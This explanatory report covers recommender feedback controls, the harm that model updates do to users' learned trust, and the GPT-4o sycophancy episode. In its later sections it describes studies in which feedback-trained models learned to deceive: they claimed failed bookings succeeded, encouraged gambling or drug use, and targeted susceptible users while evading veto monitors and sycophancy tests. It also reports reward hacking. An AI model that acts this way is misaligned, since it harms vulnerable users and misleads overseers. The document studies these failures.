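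YouTube objected that Mozilla had ignored how its systems work. A spokesperson told 9to5Google that YouTube's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair answer to the charge that the buttons are broken, but a weaker one to the charge that they mislead people, because someone who presses "Not interested" on a war video could reasonably expect fewer war videos.

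A second audit of YouTube, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), found a much larger effect from the same button. It used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of such recommendations from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video that was playing. Mozilla also found its four messages slightly less effective there.

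The difference between 11% and 88% probably has more to do with the users than with the button. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each and otherwise watched whatever they liked. The sock puppets pressed the button repeatedly and simulated no other interests. The studies also measured different things, since Mozilla looked for videos similar to one rejected video and the sock-puppet study tracked a whole topic. Together, the studies suggest that the button can clear a topic if someone uses it persistently but does little when used occasionally.

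TikTok's feed relies heavily on what people watch. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds a user would get after making different choices. They trained an account by watching videos on one topic, then copied its viewing history into new accounts and varied how the copies behaved. In the first test, two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history.

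The effect was less regular in 15 further runs, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The "Not interested" button worked better than skipping in ten runs and about equally well in the other five. The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. This brought back significantly more of the topic in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping, and in five after "Not interested". Some return is expected if the system treats a press as evidence, because watching is evidence too, but it is still a problem for someone who is trying to give up betting and lapses for one evening.

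These accounts behaved more single-mindedly than any person would, and they tested TikTok at only one point in time, so Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users will get the same results. Their method also shows how much work an outside overseer has to do. They ran the app on simulated phones, intercepted its traffic and reverse-engineered the messages that report what a user has watched. Even then, identical scripts gave different outcomes across runs, so the researchers could estimate the usual effect of a press but not forecast one person's feed.

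### Feeling in control and being in control

Users often think the buttons do less than the experiments suggest. In Mozilla's experiment, every button had some effect, and the best one prevented more than two-fifths of the bad recommendations. Yet 39.3% of the 2,758 people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. Mozilla agrees with them in its summary, which contradicts its own experiment.

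Bad recommendations were already rare, which may explain why people missed the improvement. If that best result held for all recommendations, a user would go from about 23 bad ones in a thousand to about 13. The user wouldn't notice the ten that were gone and would see each remaining one as proof that the button had failed. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they used "Not interested", more than any other explicit form of feedback, yet some found that platforms responded slowly or poorly.

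Other people don't know the controls exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* reports that 44% of 300 surveyed American adults who used YouTube were unaware of the "Not interested" button. TikTok's version is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. People use a control more when they can see it. Mozilla's volunteers gave about 80 pieces of feedback per thousand videos watched when they could see the extension's button and 37 when they could not. The data varied too much for that difference to be reliable, but after Mozilla excluded the heaviest users, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was statistically significant.

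YouTube has been changing these controls on Shorts, its short-video feed. Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025) reported that in December 2025 YouTube tested a single thumbs-down, behind a three-dot menu, that combined "Dislike" and "Not interested". YouTube has since announced that it is retiring the dislike button on Shorts to help people shape a better feed. A dislike can mean either "this is bad" or "show me less of this", so one button with one meaning should be easier to understand. Mozilla's result suggests that any gain would shrink if the remaining button were hard to find.

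### Teaching people how a recommender works

Even with clearer buttons, people still have to guess what the software does when they press one. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether a short lesson would help. They built an internet radio service called AuPair, which started from one artist and played similar music. Listeners could rate songs, say that one was too mellow, or set rules such as never playing anything from the 1980s. These controls were more explicit than those in most feeds.

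All 62 participants had a 15-minute introduction to AuPair's controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how the software worked internally, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where it got the words that described them. Everyone then used AuPair at home for five days.

Before and after, participants answered six questions. For each, they read a goal, such as hearing more music like the Beatles, and chose which of four actions would best achieve it. Correct answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1, multiplied by a confidence score from 1 to 4, so totals ran from −24 to +24. This is close to a test of predictability, because participants had to predict which action would produce a given result.

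The taught group scored higher on both the first and fifth days. Neither group's average changed reliably in between, so people learned little about how AuPair worked from five days of use. Yet the untaught group's average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same level as the taught group's 5.3.

The evidence that teaching helped people correct the recommender is weaker. Neither the taught group nor people with higher final scores were reliably more satisfied with their playlists. People whose scores rose most during the five days, however, were more likely to think that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, and they spent less time using it. Among the taught participants, those who improved most also made more adjustments. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that better understanding made people more effective. But the links were weak, and improvement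 accounted for only about 7% of the variation in whether people found the effort worthwhile. Success with the controls could also have helped people understand them. And since only the listener could judge the music, the study has no independent measure of whether the recommendations got better.

### Satisfied without understanding

One could reply that most people don't need to understand a feed as long as they enjoy it. Maes made a similar point in 1997 when she compared delegating to an agent with leaving a car at a garage. Several of these findings support her. Of the 30 people who answered Eslami and colleagues' follow-up, 24 were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and over half of the original 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter during the study. Those participants moved only 17% of the posts when given a sample of shown and hidden ones to rearrange. Nearly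 three-quarters of Mozilla's volunteers never rejected a video through the experiment. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, better understanding did not predict satisfaction. Wang and colleagues also raised their measure of users' enjoyment by 0.40% by training the model on skips, which didn't require users to understand it.

Some of this support is weaker than it looks. The people who answered the Facebook follow-up had already spent up to three hours learning what the filter did, so their answers show that most could learn about it without becoming less satisfied, but not that their earlier ignorance was harmless. The same participants wanted to change the visibility of 43% of their friends, compared with 17% of posts. Volunteers who rejected nothing may have been content, or they may have expected the button to fail.

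Satisfaction is also a poor guide to errors that people can't notice. Before the study, a user could be happy with Facebook while believing that a friend had lost interest in her, because she had no reason to suspect the feed. A car owner, by contrast, soon finds out if a mechanic has done a bad job.

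## A decision aid that is updated while people rely on it

A decision aid is software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. A doctor might use one to judge which patients are likely to return to hospital, and a bank to judge which borrowers are likely to default. Its advice turns out to be right or wrong, so people can learn over time where it tends to fail, which is hard to do with a feed. Retraining the model can make that knowledge out of date.

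Users' knowledge of when to trust an aid can become outdated even if the aid never changes. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, explains that an aid can get worse when its surroundings change. For example, a hospital may replace its records software, or wealthier people may move into the area, so that new data no longer resemble the data the model was trained on. A static aid can therefore start failing in cases where its users have learned to trust it, so developers have good reason to issue updates.

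### A better model and a worse team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make a model more accurate and still lead people to worse decisions. Its example is a doctor who decides which patients to enrol in a costly support programme after they leave hospital. Her software predicts which patients will have to come back, and it is right 95% of the time. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new mistakes, so she accepts some advice that she should now question. The same example appears in a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

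Bansal and colleagues borrowed a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. An update to a decision aid is compatible with a particular user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and the old version was right. A developer with thousands of users can't know what each of them trusts, so the researchers also defined a compatibility score that needs only the two versions and a set of cases with known answers. It is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. If h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 when a recommendation on case x is correct and 0 when it isn't, then

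C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

where both sums run over all the cases. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new mistakes. A score of 0 means that the new version is wrong wherever the old one was right.

An update can score high and still cause the doctor's problem. Suppose that 10 of her 100 patients are elderly. The old version made five mistakes, all on younger patients, and the new version makes two, both on elderly patients. The new version is right in 93 of the 95 cases that the old one got right, so the score is 0.98, but accuracy on elderly patients has dropped from 100% to 80%. No update from 95% to 98% accuracy could score lower, because the new version makes only two mistakes in every hundred cases. For accurate models, an overseer would therefore need a separate score for each group of cases that users treat differently.

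### The box game

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues built a browser game set on an assembly line. The player sees a series of objects and decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or press a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so players couldn't learn to do the task themselves. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, which might be every blue square, for example.

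Accepting a right answer earned $0.04 and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. The researchers made the penalty large to imitate high-stakes decisions. Pressing "compute" earned nothing, to represent the time spent doing the job oneself. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every answer would earn 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0 on average. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would accept only the right answers and earn an average of 0.8 × 0.04 = $0.032 per object.

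The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers updated Marvin for two of the three groups, making it right 85% of the time. The group without an update kept a Marvin that failed on the same kind of object as before. The second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the kind of object on which Marvin failed, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced new mistakes. Compared with players who had no update, those with the compatible update scored higher and those with the incompatible one scored lower, even though their Marvin had become more accurate. Both updates changed a rule with two features into a rule with three, so the added complexity alone doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) reports that performance fell after round 75 in the incompatible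 group, and the workshop paper reports that it settled again later as players relearned.

The payoffs show how bad such an update could be. Suppose that, in the worst case, it moves all of Marvin's mistakes, now 15% of objects, into the region the player trusts. A player who hasn't relearned still presses "compute" on the 20% of objects where Marvin used to fail, and accepts the rest.

| Player | Per object, before the update | Per object, after the worst-case update |
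|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | $0 | 0.85 × 0.04 − 0.15 × 0.16 = $0.010 |
| Knows where Marvin currently fails | 0.80 × 0.04 = $0.032 | 0.85 × 0.04 = $0.034 |
| Relies on knowledge from before the update | – | 0.65 × 0.04 − 0.15 × 0.16 = $0.002 |

The experienced player's earnings fall by 94%, and she would do better to forget what she knew and accept everything. Each object she handles with outdated knowledge costs her $0.030. Even if she relearns fully, she earns only $0.002 more per object than before, so she needs 15 objects to make up for each one she handled with outdated knowledge. With a compatible update, she could still earn $0.032 per object without learning anything new. The loss depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer cost only $0.04, the player with outdated knowledge would still earn $0.020 per object.

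Relearning is expensive because players learn mostly by losing money. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), a companion study by Bansal and colleagues with the same game and 25 people per condition, traces one player whose Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake on a red one. People scored higher when one combination of features described all of Marvin's failures than when it took two, and they learned consistent failures more easily than occasional ones. The study excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so ordinary users may learn more slowly.

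A hospital doctor has expertise, and might spot bad advice that a player in the game could only accept or override on the basis of Marvin's record. But relearning when to trust the advice could take her much longer. Players found out at once whether they had been right, while a doctor would have to wait weeks to see whether a patient came back. If the patient stayed well, she couldn't easily tell whether the prediction had been wrong or the support programme had worked.

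### The price of avoiding new mistakes

Standard training ignores what an earlier version got right. To see how much this matters, Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models on records from three domains. The first model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The table reports performance as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

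| Prediction | Type of model | AUC, old → new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Failure to repay a loan | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
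| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six models improved, but each also got many cases wrong that it had previously got right. The score of 0.40 means the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. These figures probably overstate the disruption from a typical product update, because few products go from 200 training examples to 5,000. A model trained on 200 examples also gets some cases right by luck, and users couldn't have learned to rely on those.

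The researchers' remedy was to make new mistakes more costly in training. Ordinary training tries to reduce a loss, L, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. They used

L_c = L + λ · D

where D equals L in cases that the old version got right and 0 in all others. The developer chooses λ. If it is 2, a mistake in a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake in a case it got wrong. As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, and then each further gain cost more. A developer who has never trained for compatibility can therefore probably get some of it cheaply.

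Preserving what a system already does well can also weaken what an update was meant to add. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a way to keep image classifiers from becoming less accurate on old categories when developers add new ones, but cautions that this may make them less accurate on the new categories.

The penalty treats all cases alike, but people mostly care about the ones they see. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises her software's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces. They proposed giving extra weight in training to each user's own past cases. For each user, they tried several weightings and kept the one that did best on cases set aside for this comparison. They scored each method by the area under a curve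 of accuracy against compatibility. On records from a tutoring system, their method improved this area by about 20% on average. One user's area improved by more than 300%, but three of the ten users did slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty.

These "users" were students whose answers the model predicted, so nobody in the experiment was deciding whether to trust it. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones, so a doctor who moved to a different clinic would lose much of the benefit. In the experiment, the researchers made sure this assumption held by shuffling each student's history.

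Personal updates could also make the aid harder to oversee. Hatherley describes a doctor who works at two hospitals where the same diagnostic system has learned from different local patients. She enters the same symptoms at both and gets different diagnoses. If every doctor had a personal version, colleagues in one department could get different diagnoses for the same symptoms, and an evaluator who had tested one doctor's version would know little about another's.

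### Language-model updates that break right answers

Researchers who study language models use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 1 − C when measured as a share of the old version's right answers. Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which gives a lower rate for the same update. If the old version got 80 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 8 of those 80 wrong, the rate is 10% by the first method and 8% by the second.

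*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In five updates within a family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125. After each update, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems that the old one had solved, which was at least 8% of them. One problem asks how many collisions occur when n cars drive towards n others. The old Qwen model wrote code that correctly returned n × n. The new model's code returned n × (n − 1) / 2, which gives three collisions instead of nine when there are three cars each way.

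An average score can hide improvements on some questions and nearly equal declines on others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and counted a change only if it was larger than the models' random variation would explain.

| Update | Average accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
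| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 37.0% → 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 44.9% → 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama got worse in physics but improved in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen got worse in law but improved in the other three. A physics student who switched to the new Llama because of its higher average would have been in much the same position as the doctor with her elderly patients.

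Some of this is less alarming than it looks. A question that a model nearly always answers correctly has little room to improve, so any change is likely to be for the worse. Cacioli also randomly swapped the version labels to see how many questions would appear to get worse by chance. The actual number was within that range for Qwen but above it for Llama. For Llama, a quarter of the changes seen when each model answered once were not reliable, and the single run missed 42% of the reliable changes. Sheng and Lu also had each model answer once, so some of their flips may be noise.

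Both studies used models with at most nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading assistants. Older evidence comes from a large commercial model, GPT-4. Cacioli cites work by Chen and colleagues in which its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Updates to the strongest current models probably turn a smaller share of right answers into wrong ones on ordinary tests, because an updated model that makes few mistakes can't be making many new ones. Updates could do more damage on difficult work, where users are also less able to notice errors.

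A language model's answers can change even if the developer doesn't update the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the individual queries that get worse results when a developer replaces the search component that finds documents for a model. Training on people's preferences can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now use negative flips to measure that damage too.

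Developers can reduce flips. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small set of extra weights on top of an updated model. Training pulled the combined model towards the new model where it predicted the next word or word fragment correctly, and towards the old one where it didn't. This cut negative flips by up to 40%. They also argue that when both versions get a question wrong, the new one should repeat the old mistake, because users may have found ways to cope with it. In principle, this doesn't make the new model less accurate, since a different wrong answer is no better. But Bansal and colleagues had tried training new models to imitate old ones, mistakes included, and got worse results than with their own penalty.

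It would also help if an assistant could warn people which answers an update had probably broken. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked well on multiple-choice questions when they counted only questions the old model had answered correctly. On the larger of their two tests, it ranked a broken answer as riskier than an intact one 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In ordinary use nobody knows which answers used to be right, and without that knowledge the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some broken answers but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain.

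The developer can detect new errors more easily than the user, because it can run both versions on the same questions and see which answers became wrong. An overseer who sees only the average score has little more warning than the doctor did. Cacioli recommends publishing, alongside that average, the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Regulators who review updates to medical devices could ask for the same comparison.

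### Telling people about an update

A notice that a model has changed doesn't explain how users should respond. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't work out why a new version answers the same input differently from the old one. A doctor who notices the difference still doesn't know whether the new diagnosis corrects a mistake or introduces one, and may assume that the latest version must be right. When human experts change their minds, by contrast, a colleague can ask them why.

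Hatherley doubts that release notes describing how a model's error rates and weak points have shifted would help much with a particular patient. They would also be impractical for a model that changed every other day, let alone every few hours. Explanations of individual answers describe only the model's current version, and they may affect how people feel more than what they do. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) found that changing a model's explanations during an update did not affect how readily people took its advice, though it could change their trust in the model and their satisfaction with it.

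Showing people the old and new versions side by side can work better, but the choice of example matters a lot. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round, the software picked a new version of the agent that matched the corrections more closely. Participants then decided whether to keep it, except in a control group that got every update automatically. In that group, 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards.

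Some participants watched both versions play the board they had just corrected. When an update had made the agent worse overall, they judged it correctly only 42.0% of the time, although the researchers had told them that updates could do harm. Others watched the board on which the two versions' scores differed most, and they were right 72.7% of the time. People naturally want to see whether the agent has learned what they taught it, and they can see this well on the familiar board, but they get little warning there of damage elsewhere.

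Satisfaction was again a poor guide to which method revealed more. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, and people who watched the familiar board gave it higher marks for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. The more revealing method would be hard to copy in an assistant, because the researchers relied on the game's scoring rule to find the most informative board, and developers have no such rule for most conversations.

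### When a mental model matters little

An update can harm people in this way only if it makes something they had learned false. If Marvin's mistakes followed no pattern that players could see, they could not learn which answers to override. They could accept every answer, and the update from 80% to 85% accuracy would raise their earnings from $0 to $0.010 per object, whichever objects it affected. An update also cannot cause this harm when a program acts on its own predictions without a person deciding which ones to follow, although its overseer would still want to know which cases it now gets wrong.

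Users also need to know less about a system's weak points when they can easily check its answers. Suppose players could pay $0.005 to find out whether Marvin's answer was right before accepting it. A player who checked every object would earn 0.80 × 0.04 − 0.005 = $0.027 before the update and $0.029 afterwards. The same worst-case update that cut an experienced player's earnings to $0.002 would slightly raise this player's earnings. In the toolbar experiment by Gajos and colleagues, checking was even easier because it took only a glance.

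People seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five experiments in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Their overreliance on the AI depended on how difficult the task was, how hard the AI's explanations were to follow, and how much money was at stake.

An easy check protects people only from the mistakes it can find. A programmer with good tests would catch the faulty collision formula within seconds, whatever she believed about the model that wrote it. If none of her tests covered that function, she would have to decide whether to trust the model based on what she had learned from using the old version.

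## Training on thumbs-up: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can also go wrong by giving people more of what they rated highly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. Researchers had warned about this kind of training five months earlier.

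### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to simulated users, and a second language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 as those users would. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Before the next round, they trained the model to write more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

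They did this in four settings where a harmful or dishonest reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouragement to give in to an urge, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the user and leave out the harm |
| Booking | A ticket or table, though the booking software always failed and the user couldn't see the error | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
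| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, which the user would enjoy at first | Play down the risks so that the user went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with an opinion implied by the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model mostly behaved well, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

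In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. That is plausible for bookings, because no customer could see the error, but many people in therapy would prefer an uncomfortable truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they approved when the model encouraged something harmful. The others approved of good advice. The model also saw notes describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else good advice. Training favoured this because it earned the most approval overall, whereas encouraging everyone would have displeased the other 98%.

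The model could also pick out susceptible users from less obvious clues. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the notes distinguished them from the others only by whether they liked red or blue. The model learned whom to mislead even faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. In another version, susceptible users and the others opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. An overseer might test a model on gullible users but could miss harmful behavior triggered by a trait like color preference, which there would be no reason to test.

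### How an average hides harm to a few

If all users talk to a model equally often, and it misbehaves in half of its conversations with 2% of them and never with anyone else, its overall rate of misconduct is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. A second model that misbehaves at random in 1% of all conversations has the same average. For a user in that 2%, the chance of encountering misconduct at least once in ten conversations is 99.9% with the first model and about 10% with the second.

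An overseer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations with the first model would have a 37% chance of seeing no misconduct. Users' ratings would be misleading. If users normally give a thumbs-up to 5% of replies, and susceptible users start approving of 25%, the overall rate rises to 5.4%. A developer comparing the two versions would record an improvement that came entirely from people approving of bad advice.

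The researchers chose the 2% figure for their experiment, so it doesn't measure how many real people are susceptible. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

### Remedies that worked in part

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. This reduced the harm only a little, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

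They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini missed this even though the researchers had explicitly told it that hiding an error counted as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the bad conversations, but the trained model could still become harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through.

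Standard tests gave little warning of the harmful behavior. The researchers used two public tests of sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One added remarks like "I think the answer is..." to quiz questions, and the other asked for comments on work that the user claimed to like or dislike. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users had been susceptible. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy model much safer.

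One reason may be that these tests measure a narrow kind of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical study, defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. Encouraging someone to start smoking again needn't involve a false belief. The tests also contained nothing to mark a user as susceptible, so they could not detect a model that behaved badly only with such users.

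The developer could do better by having a model review replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. This caught the blatant behaviour in the therapy and politics settings but often missed the subtler steering in the other two. Outside evaluators usually have no access to those conversations. When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so reading that reasoning was not a reliable substitute.

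These were simulations with small models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The booking software failed every time, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the results can't tell us how often such behaviour would arise in a real product. However, they show that a developer could create it without intending to, even if few users were susceptible.

### What real users' hearts rewarded

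Meta has tried similar training with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

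A live test compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. Compared with the version trained without the heart score, the one that gave it a small weight received 9.7% more Love reactions, and the one that tripled that weight received 28% more. If about one reply in a thousand received a heart to begin with, the 28% increase would add roughly one heart for every 3,600 replies. Both versions trained with the heart score scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and the heavier weight reduced helpfulness more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Some training also produced reward hacking, with the model repeatedly signing off "Bye! Sending Love!"

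The predictor had learned to score refusals lower, even appropriate ones, because users seldom respond well to them. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety score to counteract this bias. The outcome then depends on how the developer weights the scores.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to win heart reactions, the predicted and actual changes in those reactions had a correlation of 0.95. With such a forecasting tool, a developer can anticipate whether people will like an update, but it would need different evidence to know whether they should like it.

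### The April update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The update also made ChatGPT more likely to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

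By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Changing the prompt is quick but affects a model's behaviour less than further training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users got it first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

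OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make ChatGPT more proactive. Readers could learn from the entry that the model had changed, but it didn't mention the new reward signal or suggest that ChatGPT might become less candid.

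### How several improvements became one fault

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

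Two changes to a training reward can each look harmless when tested separately but favour flattery when combined. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.8. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average. Suppose the primary signal starts with all the weight, and each change moves 25 percentage points of it to user approval. Either change alone leaves the primary signal with 75%, and the honest answer wins by about 0.73 to 0.65. Both together leave it with 50%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

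OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave neither the weights nor an experiment separating the causes. One model designer offered another explanation, writing that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

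It is also unclear how new it was for OpenAI to train on user ratings. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company apparently hadn't trained on ratings in this way before, despite collecting them for years. But OpenAI had earlier described teaching models with ratings as normal practice. Both could be true if it had previously used ratings differently, such as to select examples.

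### Why the review let it through

OpenAI checked the update in four main ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user might attempt, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No reported reason to stop |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who used it | Some thought it "slightly off" |
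| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users appeared to like it |

None of the offline tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered attempts to misuse the model, and a model can flatter users who aren't misusing it.

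OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up in the user trial to judge whether people were better off with it, so the trial probably wasn't the independent confirmation it appeared to be. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether people had approved of better answers or of flattery.

Only the expert testers raised a concern during the process, and accounts of what they reported differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep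 conversations going, and three employees recalled that the team had created an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. The staff may have discussed the problem without recording it as a formal objection.

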